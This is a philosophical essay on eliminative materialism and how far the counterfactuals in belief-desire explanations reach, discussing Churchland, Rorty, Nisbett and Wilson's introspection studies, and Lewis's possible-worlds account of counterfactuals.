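# Eliminative materialism and the counterfactual test of belief-desire explanation

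## What does eliminative materialism deny?

Eliminative materialism is the view that some or all of the mental states people talk about every day, especially beliefs and desires, do not exist. Most materialists think that beliefs are real and are, in one way or another, states of the brain. Eliminativists think that nothing in the brain matches what people mean by "belief", and that a finished science of the mind will stop using beliefs to explain behavior, much as medicine stopped using demons to explain illness.

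The explanations at stake are ordinary ones. Suppose someone says that a woman walked to a café because she wanted coffee and believed the café was open. He is claiming that she had two states, a want and a belief, each about something in particular, and that together they caused the walk. He is also implying that she needed both: she would have stayed at home if she had wanted coffee but thought the café was shut, or if she had known it was open but not wanted coffee.

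*Folk psychology* is the practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe, want and intend. The philosopher William Lycan describes it as a stock of common-sense generalizations that nearly everyone tacitly accepts and expects others to accept. One of his examples is that people don't like having their toes stepped on. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing, wanting or hoping that something is the case. Its *content* is what the state is about, given by a "that" clause such as "that the café is open". Different attitudes can have the same content. The woman believes that the café is open, and the owner of a rival café may fear that it is.

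Paul Churchland (1981) compares these attitudes with physical quantities in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the source of much of the modern debate. Putting a proposition into "believes that *p*" yields a definite property, just as putting a number into "has a mass of *n* kilograms" does. Physical laws use relations among the numbers. For example, a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*. On his account, folk-psychological laws use logical relations among the propositions. Two of the laws he writes out are enough to explain why the woman goes to the café.

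- *The inference law.* If someone believes that *p*, and also believes that *p* implies *q*, then, confusion and distraction aside, she believes that *q*.
- *The action law.* If someone desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring *p* about, and is able to make *q* true, then she makes *q* true, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers some other way.

She believes that the café is open and that if it is open, walking there will get her coffee. By the inference law, she believes that walking there will get her coffee. She wants coffee, can walk, and has nothing more pressing on her mind, so by the action law she walks there.

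Laws like these support *counterfactuals*, statements of what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if she had believed the café was shut, she would have stayed in. One way to check such a statement is through an *intervention*, in which someone changes one variable from outside and looks at what else changes. Suppose a friend rings as she is putting on her coat and tells her, falsely, that the café has closed for the week. The call changes her belief but not her desire for coffee. If she then takes her coat off, that is decent evidence that the belief mattered.

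If she really has the belief, then some particular physical state plays the role of that belief on this occasion. That state is the belief's *realizer*. The realizer could be different next week, or in another customer's head. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, emphasize that very different physical systems could share one belief. Eliminativists think that nothing in anybody's head plays that role.

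### The thesis

Churchland calls folk psychology "a radically false theory", so defective that completed neuroscience will eventually displace both its principles and its ontology rather than smoothly reduce them. The principles are laws like the two above. The ontology is the set of things that must exist if the theory is true, chiefly beliefs and desires.

It matters that he includes the ontology, because a theory can be badly wrong about something that exists, as geocentric astronomy was about Mars. If folk psychology were wrong only in that way, people would have beliefs but misunderstand how beliefs behave. The eliminativist needs a worse failure, in which the word "belief" refers to nothing.

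The thesis is also a forecast about a science that does not exist yet, as Churchland acknowledges. He argues that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, has changed little since the Greeks, and fits badly with the rest of science. For now, he says, these problems justify only treating folk psychology as a serious candidate for elimination.

He sorts the rival positions on mind and body by whether they expect neuroscience to reduce folk psychology. Identity theorists expect a smooth reduction, with each kind of mental state turning out to be a kind of brain state. Dualists expect no reduction, because they take beliefs to belong to a nonphysical domain. Functionalists expect none either, because they take beliefs to be features of an abstract organization that many different materials could have. Eliminativists also expect no reduction, because they think folk psychology is too confused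 to reduce to anything.

Churchland allows that the right account of thinking may be abstract and functional, so he is not demanding that beliefs correspond to distinct clumps of neurons. He expects the right account, at whatever level it is given, to resemble folk psychology only about as closely as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

Some of his critics reply that ordinary people are not doing science when they talk about what someone believes, so there is no theory to refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, however, the eliminativist needs to claim only that the ordinary concept of belief includes some requirements and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. The concept of a cherub presumably belongs to no quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think cherubs might exist. For belief, the usual requirements are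 causal and semantic. The woman's belief has to be the kind of state that seeing the café's lights on would produce, and that combines with a desire to make her walk. It also has to be about the café. An eliminativist denies that any inner state has both sets of properties.

### Light and demons

A new scientific theory often changes what people thought about something without denying that it exists. When physicists came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation, they discarded many earlier ideas about light but still accepted that light exists. Demons were rejected altogether, because modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that one could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit. In 1974, Steven Savitt called the first kind of theory change, which includes reduction, ontologically conservative and the second kind ontologically radical. Eliminativists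 predict that the theory change for belief will be radical.

The demon comparison owes most to Richard Rorty's *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), which imagines a tribe that blames each illness on a different demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, the witch doctors can see a blue demon with a long nose beside epileptics and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. They also know useful things, for instance that the red demon dislikes a certain mould, so they give the mould to pneumonia patients.

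Rorty imagines a tribe that blames disease on demons, which only its witch doctors can see. A visitor tells the tribe that germs cause disease and that the demons are hallucinations caused by mushrooms. A witch doctor can accept every laboratory result and reply that demons and germs always occur together, and that each is necessary for the illness but neither is sufficient. None of his predictions has failed. Rorty thinks the best answer is that medicine is simpler without demons. Anyone who keeps them has to explain why germs cannot cause disease by themselves and why only witch doctors can see demons, and gains nothing in return. So even a clear case of elimination may never involve a single decisive experiment, which is a reason to be cautious about demanding one against belief.

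A science can also drop a word without denying that the thing exists. Doctors no longer diagnose "consumption", but the patients who had it had a real disease, which is now called tuberculosis. Botanists have little use for the category of weeds, since it groups unrelated plants by what gardeners dislike, but weeds still exist. Some philosophers have proposed breaking up everyday mental categories on similar grounds. Paul Griffiths, for example, argued in 1997 that "emotion" covers several different kinds of state. People sometimes call such proposals eliminativist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them from eliminativism. That seems right, because a person can hold that "belief" is a poor category for science while agreeing that the woman has a belief about the café.

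### From sensations to beliefs

C. D. Broad quickly dismissed a view of this kind in 1925 as self-contradictory, because it seemed to imply that people misjudge their own minds, and a misjudgment is itself a mental state. Philosophers took the idea seriously only after Sellars suggested, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), that people's conception of the mental may come from a theoretical framework they inherit from their culture. Most philosophers had assumed that it came from direct introspection. Sellars thought the framework was correct, but others explored the possibility that, like any theory, it could be false.

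In 1960, W. V. O. Quine asked what mental states add to the bodily states that accompany them: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He then doubted that eliminating mental states differed in any interesting way from explaining them as physical states. In 1963, Paul Feyerabend saw a large difference. He took mental processes, as commonly understood, to be essentially nonphysical, so if everything is physical, there are no such processes.

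Rorty held both that what people now call sensations may be identical with certain brain processes and that future science may want to deny that there are any sensations. Cornman (1968), in *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations*, introduced the name "eliminative materialism" for attempts to get rid of mental phenomena instead of reducing them, and tried to show that Rorty's two claims were at least consistent. People who spoke of Zeus's thunderbolts were picking out real electrical discharges, but no thunderbolt of Zeus's ever existed. "Water" picks out collections of H<sub>2</sub>O molecules, and water does exist. So a word can pick out something real and still misdescribe it so badly that the thing described does not exist. Cornman doubted that this was true of sensations, since Zeus is posited to explain lightning, whereas people report their pains because they feel them.

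Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, challenged Rorty on the same point. Rorty held that we still say tables exist after learning that they are clouds of molecules, but stopped saying demons exist after discovering germs, because giving up the word "table" would be monstrously inconvenient. But he also conceded that giving up "sensation" would be extremely impractical. By his own standard, then, sensations are like tables, and there is no reason to deny that they exist. Lycan and Pappas distinguished two positions that Rorty had conflated: reductive materialism, on which sensations exist and are brain processes, and strong eliminativism, on which the word "sensation", like "unicorn", denotes nothing. Later eliminativists mostly mean the strong version, applied to belief.

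That change of subject came after Rorty, who had limited his claim to sensations in a footnote because he thought that thoughts would raise separate problems about meaning and aboutness. In 1981 Paul Churchland wrote that the old worries over "raw feels" were dissolving and that resistance to materialism had moved to the propositional attitudes. Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) argued that even a computational psychology should stop classifying inner states by their content. Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy* (1986) drew pessimistic conclusions about common-sense mental states from the progress of neuroscience.

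Some philosophers, such as Keith Frankish, are eliminativists about conscious experience. Frankish argues that introspection misrepresents experiences as having a felt quality that they lack. A philosopher can accept or reject this view whatever she thinks about belief. The explanation of the woman's walk to the café depends on what she wants and believes, not on how the coffee tastes to her.

### Two kinds of counterfactual

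Eliminativists do not have to say that the friend's explanation is useless. Churchland calls the ordinary person's success in predicting others remarkable, and he says that one use of folk-psychological laws is to justify counterfactuals about behaviour. For example, the woman would have stayed in if she had believed the café was shut, and she would have gone to the bakery if she had wanted bread. These *behaviour-level counterfactuals* concern what an agent would have done if she had believed or wanted something else. Both sides can accept many of them.

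A *brain-level counterfactual* concerns what would have followed from a specified change in neural activity or wiring. Suppose a surgeon had cut the firing rate of some ten thousand neurons in her temporal lobe by a third as she reached for her coat. Would she still have gone? We can't tell from "She wants coffee and believes the café is open" alone. We also need to know how the surgeon's change affected her belief and her want. If the belief has a realizer, this question has an answer, though it is hard to find. The change either disrupted the realizer or left it working, and the action law then applies as before. If nothing in her brain realizes the belief, there is no effect on the belief to discover.

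Rorty's tribe shows how much the two kinds of counterfactual can differ. Suppose that the mould works as penicillin does, by killing bacteria. The witch doctor says that without the mould the red demon would have stayed and the patient would have died. He is right about the patient. Now suppose the bacteria mutate so that the mould no longer harms them. On the witch doctor's theory, the demon's tastes have not changed, so he expects a recovery, but the patient dies. His theory worked for changes he could describe as pleasing or annoying a demon, but it gave no guidance about changes to the bacteria. By contrast, light is electromagnetic radiation, so a physicist who alters the wavelength alters the light, and she can say what colour people will now see.

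The dispute over belief can therefore be put as a question about what the woman would do if her brain were altered. Counterfactuals about her behaviour alone do not separate the two sides, because a true theory of her inner states and a good shorthand for her habits would both get them right. If beliefs are like light, some changes to her brain are changes to what she believes, and the laws of folk psychology should still predict what she does after them. If beliefs are like demons, the predictions should fail at about the point where an experimenter stops talking to her and starts altering neurons.

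The test is separate from the thesis, though. A defender of belief can say that the friend was never offering a theory of neurons, and that an explanation isn't wrong about a change just because it doesn't cover it. Someone could also accept that belief-desire explanations fail at the level of neurons and still think the woman believes the café is open, if having a belief requires less than the eliminativist supposes.

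## Why would anyone think folk psychology is a failed theory?

In his 1981 case against belief, Churchland assessed folk psychology as one might assess any empirical theory. He asked how much it explains, whether it has improved, and how well it fits with the sciences around it, and he thought it did badly on every count. His case did not rest on an experiment in which someone altered a brain and a belief-desire explanation then failed.

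### Everyday success

An obvious point in favour of folk psychology is that it works. If you ask people what a motorist will do as she approaches a red light, almost everyone says she will stop. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) observe in *What is Folk Psychology?* that the vast majority of such everyday predictions come true. Philosophers including Patricia Kitcher (1984) and Jerry Fodor (1987) have used this success to defend folk psychology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, the best explanation of the success is that folk psychology is roughly true, and therefore that beliefs really exist.

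Churchland grants the success but suspects that it owes more to "selective application and forced interpretation" than to insight. If the woman who wanted coffee stays at home after all, her friend doesn't have to give up any law of folk psychology. He can say that she was more tired than he realized, or must have thought the café was shut. According to *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat* (van der Burg and Eardley, 2000), people also judge such predictions coarsely. We expect someone to turn up because she promised to, and if she doesn't, we readily blame some ordinary mishap. Eliminativists add that vitalism and phlogiston also looked successful to people who had no better theory.

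Drivers at red lights are weak evidence either way, since anyone who had noticed that drivers stop at red lights could predict it without thinking about beliefs. Better evidence comes from cases where the only thing that changes is someone's information. If someone emails forty people that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday, most of them will turn up on Thursday. We couldn't predict that from their past habits, but we can by assuming that they believe the meeting is on Thursday and want to attend it. We also can't be forcing an interpretation onto their behavior, because we make the prediction before they act. So Churchland's suspicion looks overstated. Still, success of this kind doesn't settle whether beliefs exist, since Rorty's witch doctors also predicted recoveries correctly.

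### What it leaves unexplained

Churchland's first objection is that belief and desire alone leave much of mental life unexplained. His examples include mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, and the purpose of sleep. Knowing what people believe and want also does not tell us how they catch a fly ball on the run, hit a moving car with a snowball, or see a three-dimensional world from two flat retinal images.

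Churchland worries most about learning. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes, but an infant must first learn how to form and use them, and she can hardly do that by using attitudes she can't yet form. Churchland acknowledges in a footnote that Fodor's theory offers an answer. If infants and animals think in a sentence-like inner code from birth (the *language of thought*), they do not have to learn how to form and use propositional attitudes.

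Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, reply that nobody should have expected one theory to cover all this. Before a science matures, people are bad at guessing which phenomena share an explanation. Critics of Lavoisier, for example, complained that his chemistry explained how metals form compounds but not why metals are shiny. Similarly, a theory that explains why the woman walked to the café can be true even if it doesn't explain how she kept her balance on the way.

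This seems right about sleep and snowballs, and Churchland himself says only that such failures make it a real possibility that folk psychology is false. Memory and learning are harder to set aside, though, because people are supposed to acquire beliefs by learning and keep them in memory. Someone who cannot explain how a brain stores a belief will also struggle to say which changes to that brain would remove it.

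### Twenty-five centuries without improvement

People once explained far more of the world by appeal to minds. They thought the wind could be angry, the moon jealous and the river generous, and they made sacrifices to change the gods' moods. Churchland describes the history since then as a retreat, in which people gradually stopped applying folk psychology literally to anything but humans and the higher animals. Even for these, he says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He calls folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

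In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) makes this second charge more exact. He concedes that nothing predicts what a few people nearby will do in the near future better than folk psychology, but adds that it has no competitors. Its predictions get worse for larger groups, people further away, and more distant times. The friend can predict where the woman will have coffee this morning, but not where two thousand of her neighbours will have theirs in ten years. Rosenberg argues that neither the range nor the precision of these predictions has improved in millennia. Nor has anyone developed good measures of belief and desire, or systematically worked out what interferes with their usual effects. That is why Churchland's inference law still needs the vague proviso "barring confusion, distraction, etc." According to Rosenberg, even behavioural economists, who tried to improve a formal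 version of the theory in the laboratory, have not made its quantitative predictions any better.

Horgan and Woodward doubt that folk psychology has stagnated. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to explain behaviour by enduring character traits, whereas their twentieth-century descendants often appealed to the situation. They invite readers to compare Jane Austen with John Barth. Their second example of change is that people have become more willing to cite unconscious beliefs and motives. The first example is rather weak, because neither a character trait nor a situation is a propositional attitude. The second is better, because it extends belief-desire explanation to beliefs that the agent would deny having.

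Their stronger reply is that psychologists have used belief and desire in experimental research. Attribution theory, which deals with how people explain behaviour, and cognitive dissonance theory, which deals with how people respond to conflicts among their attitudes, both use states much like beliefs and desires. Horgan and Woodward report that theories of this general kind have yielded surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. Rejecting these theories because ordinary people haven't improved their own version would be like rejecting a physics of central forces because everyday ideas of pushing and pulling haven't advanced. Besides, most people who use folk psychology are, like detectives, applying familiar generalizations to particular cases rather than looking for new laws.

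These replies answer the charge of sterility better than they answer Rosenberg's complaint about precision. But a lack of precision is poor evidence that something doesn't exist. For millennia people judged heat by touch and got no more precise at it, though the differences in temperature were real. Then someone built a thermometer, and Rosenberg can fairly ask what instrument could measure belief. He thinks neuroscientists studying the hippocampus have found what really guides behaviour, and that it is nothing like a belief.

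### Isolation from the physical sciences

Churchland thinks folk psychology does worst on his third charge. Physicists, chemists, biologists and neuroscientists are building one connected account of what humans are and how they behave, and he sees no sign that beliefs and desires will reduce to anything in it. An ideal reduction would pair each term of the old theory with a term of the new one, so that the old theory's central laws followed from the new theory's laws. For belief, neuroscientists would need to describe a type of brain state that people have when they believe that the café is open, and then derive something like the action law from what they know about such states.

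The history of common sense makes him more pessimistic. People once thought it obvious that a moving object left to itself soon comes to rest, and that the heavens turn daily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that folk biology and folk theories of disease also proved badly wrong, and that the mind is a harder subject than any of these. It would be surprising if common sense were right only this time. *Folklore Mind* (2015) points out that folk astronomy was based on solid everyday evidence, because the sun really does look as if it goes round the earth. Scientific astronomy replaced it mostly because it clearly worked much better. Cognitive science isn't yet clearly better than the friend at predicting where the woman will go for coffee.

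The historical record is also more mixed than this argument requires. Horgan and Woodward mention ordinary causal judgments that have survived, such as that a rock shattered a pot or that a camel died for lack of water. The theory behind these judgments has presumably changed very little in a thousand years, but nobody thinks the judgments are probably false. Common-sense theories may look worse than they are because people tend to notice them only once a science has contradicted them.

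Horgan and Woodward agree with Churchland that the prospects for reduction are poor, but they call it a fallacy to infer that folk psychology is false. Donald Davidson had already described another possibility, *anomalous monism*. On this view, every particular mental event is a particular brain event, but no systematic laws connect types of mental event with types of brain event. The woman and another customer might have the same belief, realized by brain states with nothing neurologically interesting in common. Both beliefs could still exist, and each could cause a walk to the café.

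Churchland had already answered a similar defence, the functionalist's claim that beliefs are abstract states. Alchemists held that a spirit called "mercury" made metals shiny and made them melt. Churchland imagines an alchemist who has heard of modern chemistry and wants to save the theory. He says that being "ensouled by mercury" was always just an abstract state, defined by such things as reflecting light and melting when heated. Many materials can be in that state, he argues, so discoveries about atoms don't threaten his theory. One could rescue phlogiston or the four humours in the same way. Churchland objects that the functionalist's defence would have sounded just as good whatever inner states our folklore had ascribed to us.

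Horgan and Woodward are right that an irreducible theory may be true, and Churchland is right that calling a theory abstract gives no reason to believe it. So defenders of belief need to show that beliefs differ from the alchemists' spirits in some other way. One possible difference is in what happens under intervention. An alchemist who identifies gold by its colour and shine will count a polished brass ring as gold and be wrong about what happens when someone drops it in nitric acid, which dissolves brass but not gold. If beliefs are real, two people who share a belief and want the same things should respond in similar ways when someone changes that belief, even if their brains realize it differently.

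### Do people know why they act?

Many readers will feel that comparisons with alchemy are irrelevant, because they can tell that they have beliefs by attending to their own minds. Churchland replies that introspection is a learned habit of applying concepts to one's inner states, so it is only as trustworthy as those concepts. People in antiquity were just as certain that they could see the heavens turning, when in fact the Earth was rotating.

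Psychologists have separate evidence that people often misjudge the causes of what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small studies in which experimenters varied some factor, measured its effect on what people did, and compared that effect with people's own account of it.

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again favoured the right-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people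 with the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing the first things they see.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the eight word pairs that served as cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, even though nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs. They more often said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected their answers. For some target words, though, many more students reported an influence than the cues could plausibly have influenced.

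Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not.

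We can't infer from these results how often people misjudge the causes of their behaviour in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than their subjects'. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. The critics reanalysed one related study and found clear evidence that people did have access to what was influencing them.

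More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair, but have no idea that the stockings' position had influenced her. The article also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but no experimental programme was continuing its work when Johansson, Hall and colleagues took up the question in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). Johansson and Hall are known for experiments on *choice blindness*. An experimenter shows someone two photographs of faces and asks which is more attractive. He then secretly swaps the photographs, hands over the rejected one, and asks the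 person why she chose it. Many people do not notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they did not make. The experimenter changes the apparent outcome of the choice, whereas Nisbett and Wilson looked at a possible cause of it. Because the swap comes after the choice, the experiment can show that people produce sincere reasons very easily, but not why they made their original choice.

Neither method gives any reason to think that these people's beliefs had no effect on what they did. The shopper who pointed to the right-most stockings presumably believed that they were the best and wanted to answer the question, which explains why she pointed to them. Her mistake was about how she came to have that belief. To show that the belief did nothing, someone would have to change it and find that her behaviour stayed the same. For example, the interviewer could have told some shoppers that the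 right-most pair had a flaw. If they had still picked it as the best, it would start to look as if their beliefs about quality didn't affect their choice. So the studies are a good reason not to take "I did it because I believed this" on trust, even from a sincere speaker, but they are much weaker evidence for eliminativism.

### Is it a theory at all?

Another way to defend folk psychology is to deny that it is a theory, since then it cannot be a failed one. Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman think the friend can predict the woman's walk without using any laws about belief. He imagines wanting coffee and believing the café is open, and feeds these pretend states into his own decision-making system. He then predicts that she will act on the resulting decision, but doesn't act on it himself.

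In 1992, Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that if simulation theory is correct, eliminativists have nothing to attack. Stich later changed his mind, largely because of Ravenscroft. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that "folk psychology" can mean whatever mechanism in the friend's head produces his predictions, and that mechanism might be just a set of instructions, like a recipe, which is neither true nor false. But "folk psychology" can also mean a theory that someone could write down by systematizing the generalizations that ordinary people accept. Most people would agree, for instance, that someone who thinks all scorpions are poisonous and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion will typically conclude that Henry's pet is poisonous. The claims in this written theory could be false even if nobody uses them to predict anything.

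This gives the eliminativist a theory to refute, though not a very satisfying one. There may be several equally simple ways to systematize the same generalizations, and no fact about which is *the* folk theory. Refuting one of them might also reveal nothing about how people actually predict each other.

van der Burg and Eardley think that folk psychology is more like a collection of technologies than a theory. Craftsmen have often had techniques that worked well before anyone could explain why. The two authors also doubt that ordinary people could use a completed neuroscience in its place. The brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, and it is not obvious that anyone could put a theory of all that activity into everyday language and still get on with other people better than they do now. After all, relativity has not displaced the language of Newtonian physics. They accept that people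 might abandon folk psychology through some social or technological upheaval, but they consider its future "a matter for gamblers rather than analysts".

This mainly concerns whether people will stop talking about beliefs, and they could keep talking about them even if beliefs did not exist. Eliminativists also don't need to claim that folk psychology is a theory. As with cherubs, it is enough that the concept of belief sets requirements that nothing meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a speculative account of how this could be true even if people predict each other by simulation. The friend's decision-making system might run on states that are nothing like beliefs and desires but that he mistakes for them. If the woman's system works the same way, his predictions about her will be right, although neither of them has any beliefs.

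How plausible eliminative materialism is depends on how much the concept of belief requires, and some philosophers think it requires very little. But a friend who says she went to a café because she believed it was open is claiming at least that her belief made a difference to whether she went.

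## How far do the counterfactuals of a belief-desire explanation reach?

If the woman's belief made a difference, something would have gone differently without it. Her friend can tell us that she would have stayed at home, but not what her neurons would have been doing instead. An eliminativist may suspect that the friend was only summing up what she tends to do, not describing anything inside her.

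### The shorthand argument

The suspicion can be turned into an argument. What follows is a reconstruction, not any one philosopher's own argument.

1. A causal explanation supports counterfactuals about what would have happened if the cause had been different.
2. Belief-desire explanations support behaviour-level counterfactuals, such as "if she had believed the café was shut, she would have stayed in".
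3. They do not settle what would have followed from a specified change to her neurons, or which brain state she would have been in without the belief.
4. An explanation describes the inner causes of behaviour only if it settles such things.
5. So belief-desire explanations summarise behaviour and do not describe its inner causes.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepts a stronger claim than premise 1, namely that causation consists in chains of counterfactual dependence. Kroedel, in *Theories of the Mind and Theories of Causation*, is more cautious, because some effects have a backup cause. Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle. Billy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Suzy's would have broken it if his had missed. Similarly, a neighbour might have been on his way to drag the woman to the café whatever she believed. Her belief would still have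 caused her to set out, although she would have gone without it. So premise 1 needs some exceptions, but they don't matter much here, since nobody was coming to drag her out.

Both sides accept premise 2. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen argues that anyone who is good at predicting people from their beliefs must also know what those people would do if they believed something else.

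The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* supports the first half of premise 3. It considers predicting an AI system's behavior by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and argues that these predictions need added assumptions about the system's inner workings if they are to hold in unfamiliar conditions. A surgeon's change to ten thousand neurons would create such conditions.

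Premise 4, the step from "the friend leaves the neurons out" to "the friend isn't describing inner causes", needs more defence than the other premises.

### "Had she not believed it was open"

There are many ways not to believe something. The woman might have believed the café was shut, had no idea either way, never heard of the place, or been asleep. If she had no idea, she might well have walked over to look. The friend presumably means that she would have thought it was shut. But even that belief fits a huge number of brain states. She might have read a notice, misremembered the opening hours, or taken Tuesday for Sunday, and each would have left her brain in a different state.

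Kroedel illustrates the problem with an example from Lewis. Whether a picture made of dots is symmetrical depends entirely on the arrangement of the dots, but many different arrangements are symmetrical. Take a three-by-three grid in which each square is either black or white. There are 512 possible patterns, and 32 of them are symmetrical in the sense that they look the same after a half turn. If the actual pattern is one of the 32, there are 480 patterns it could have been had it not been symmetrical. Even if we allow only the smallest possible change, eight remain, because changing any one square except the centre would break the symmetry. The lack of symmetry does not determine which of the eight it would have been, and a brain has many more parts that could differ.

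A further problem, usually called *holism*, is that what a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs, and she can't drop one belief without adjusting some of the others. Suppose the woman saw the café's lights on as she drew her curtains. If she hadn't believed the café was open, she might have missed the lights, or thought that the owner had left them on overnight. Or she might have believed that it was a public holiday, in which case she would also have believed that her sister was at home, and might have walked right past the café to visit her.

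So a person can't lose just one belief while the rest of her mind stays exactly as it was, and probably no change to her brain would have precisely that effect. This makes the friend's counterfactual less precise than it sounds, but not false, because in most of the likely scenarios where she didn't believe the café was open, she would not have gone there for coffee.

### Other things being equal

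Like the laws of folk psychology, ordinary counterfactuals need provisos. Kroedel gives the example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it and it had been wet. Both claims can be true because when we imagine striking the match, we imagine a dry one. Likewise, the woman would have stayed in if she had believed the café was shut, but not if she had also promised to meet someone on the pavement outside.

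The friend can usually rely on the proviso "other things being equal" without stating it, because he knows roughly what a normal morning is like. The surgeon can't, because the neurons that help the woman believe that the café is open probably also help her remember the way there or recall what day it is. Changing them would alter several things at once, and the proviso excludes such cases.

Suppose we somehow knew that the surgeon's change would remove the belief. It is tempting to reason as follows:

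- If the surgeon made the change, she would not believe the café was open.
- If she did not believe the café was open, she would stay in.
- So if the surgeon made the change, she would stay in.

But counterfactuals do not chain like this. Kroedel says that if he were king, he would wear a crown, and that if he wore a crown, people would find him ridiculous. It doesn't follow that people would find him ridiculous if he were king. When we imagine him in a crown, we imagine that he got it from a fancy-dress shop, not at a coronation. Similarly, when the friend imagines the woman without her belief, he imagines a notice on the café door, not brain surgery. Surgery might remove the belief but leave her so confused that she wandered out anyway.

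The inference becomes valid if we change its second line to "If the surgeon made the change and she did not believe the café was open, she would stay in". But the new line is a brain-level counterfactual, and the friend has told us nothing that gives us a reason to accept it.

Still, premise 3 overstates the gap a little. Kroedel also describes a valid way to add detail to a counterfactual. Suppose that if A were the case, C would be, and that if A were the case, B might be. Then if A and B were both the case, C would be. Let A be the woman's not believing that the café is open, C her staying in, and B any one of the brain states she might have been in without the belief. If the friend is right, she would have stayed in had she lacked the belief and been in that state. He can't list those states, but a neuroscientist who could list them would be in a position to prove him wrong.

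### The nearest possible world

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained counterfactuals in terms of *possible worlds*, complete ways things might have been. On Lewis's account, if A is possible, "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when some world where A and C both hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A holds and C doesn't. Stalnaker's 1968 account is much the same, except that he assumed there is always a single most similar world where A holds, while Lewis allowed ties.

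On the grid, the eight smallest changes are tied. So Lewis would count it as false that the top left square would have been different if the pattern had not been symmetrical. Stalnaker, in his later work, would count it as neither true nor false. On either account, it is true that exactly one square would have been different, so a counterfactual can be true even when no more detailed version of it is true.

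The account gives no answers until someone decides which similarities matter. Kit Fine objected that it seems to make a mess of "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". If the signal had fizzled out in the wire, the world would have stayed far more like ours. Lewis replies with an order of priorities:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
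2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about a great deal.

On these priorities, the nearest world in which Nixon presses the button matches ours exactly until shortly before he acts. Then a tiny miracle occurs: "Perhaps a few extra neurons fire in some corner of Nixon's brain." He presses the button and the missiles launch. Preventing the launch would take a second miracle, which would restore only an approximate match because his fingerprints would still be on the button.

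Lewis already understands "if he had acted differently" to involve a small, unspecified change in somebody's neurons, and he does not think we need to know which neurons. He says there may be several ways for the world to get from its actual past to the moment we are imagining, so there may be no true counterfactuals about the details. Similarly, if a match is lying a foot away from its box, someone has to move it before she can strike it, but there may be no fact about exactly how she would have moved it. If Lewis is right, the friend can't tell us which brain state would have replaced the actual one partly because there is no fact about which it would have been, and this problem is not specific to beliefs.

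Lewis's priorities do cause trouble for the café example, though. Suppose everything stays the same until the woman reaches for her coat, and a small miracle then removes her belief that the café is open. She still remembers seeing its lights on, so by Churchland's inference law she would probably work out within seconds that it was open, and go. To get the morning the friend has in mind, we have to start the change earlier, perhaps by having her look the other way as she draws the curtains. Lewis can allow this, because he thinks counterfactuals are vague and context settles how to read them, but then the answer depends heavily on context.

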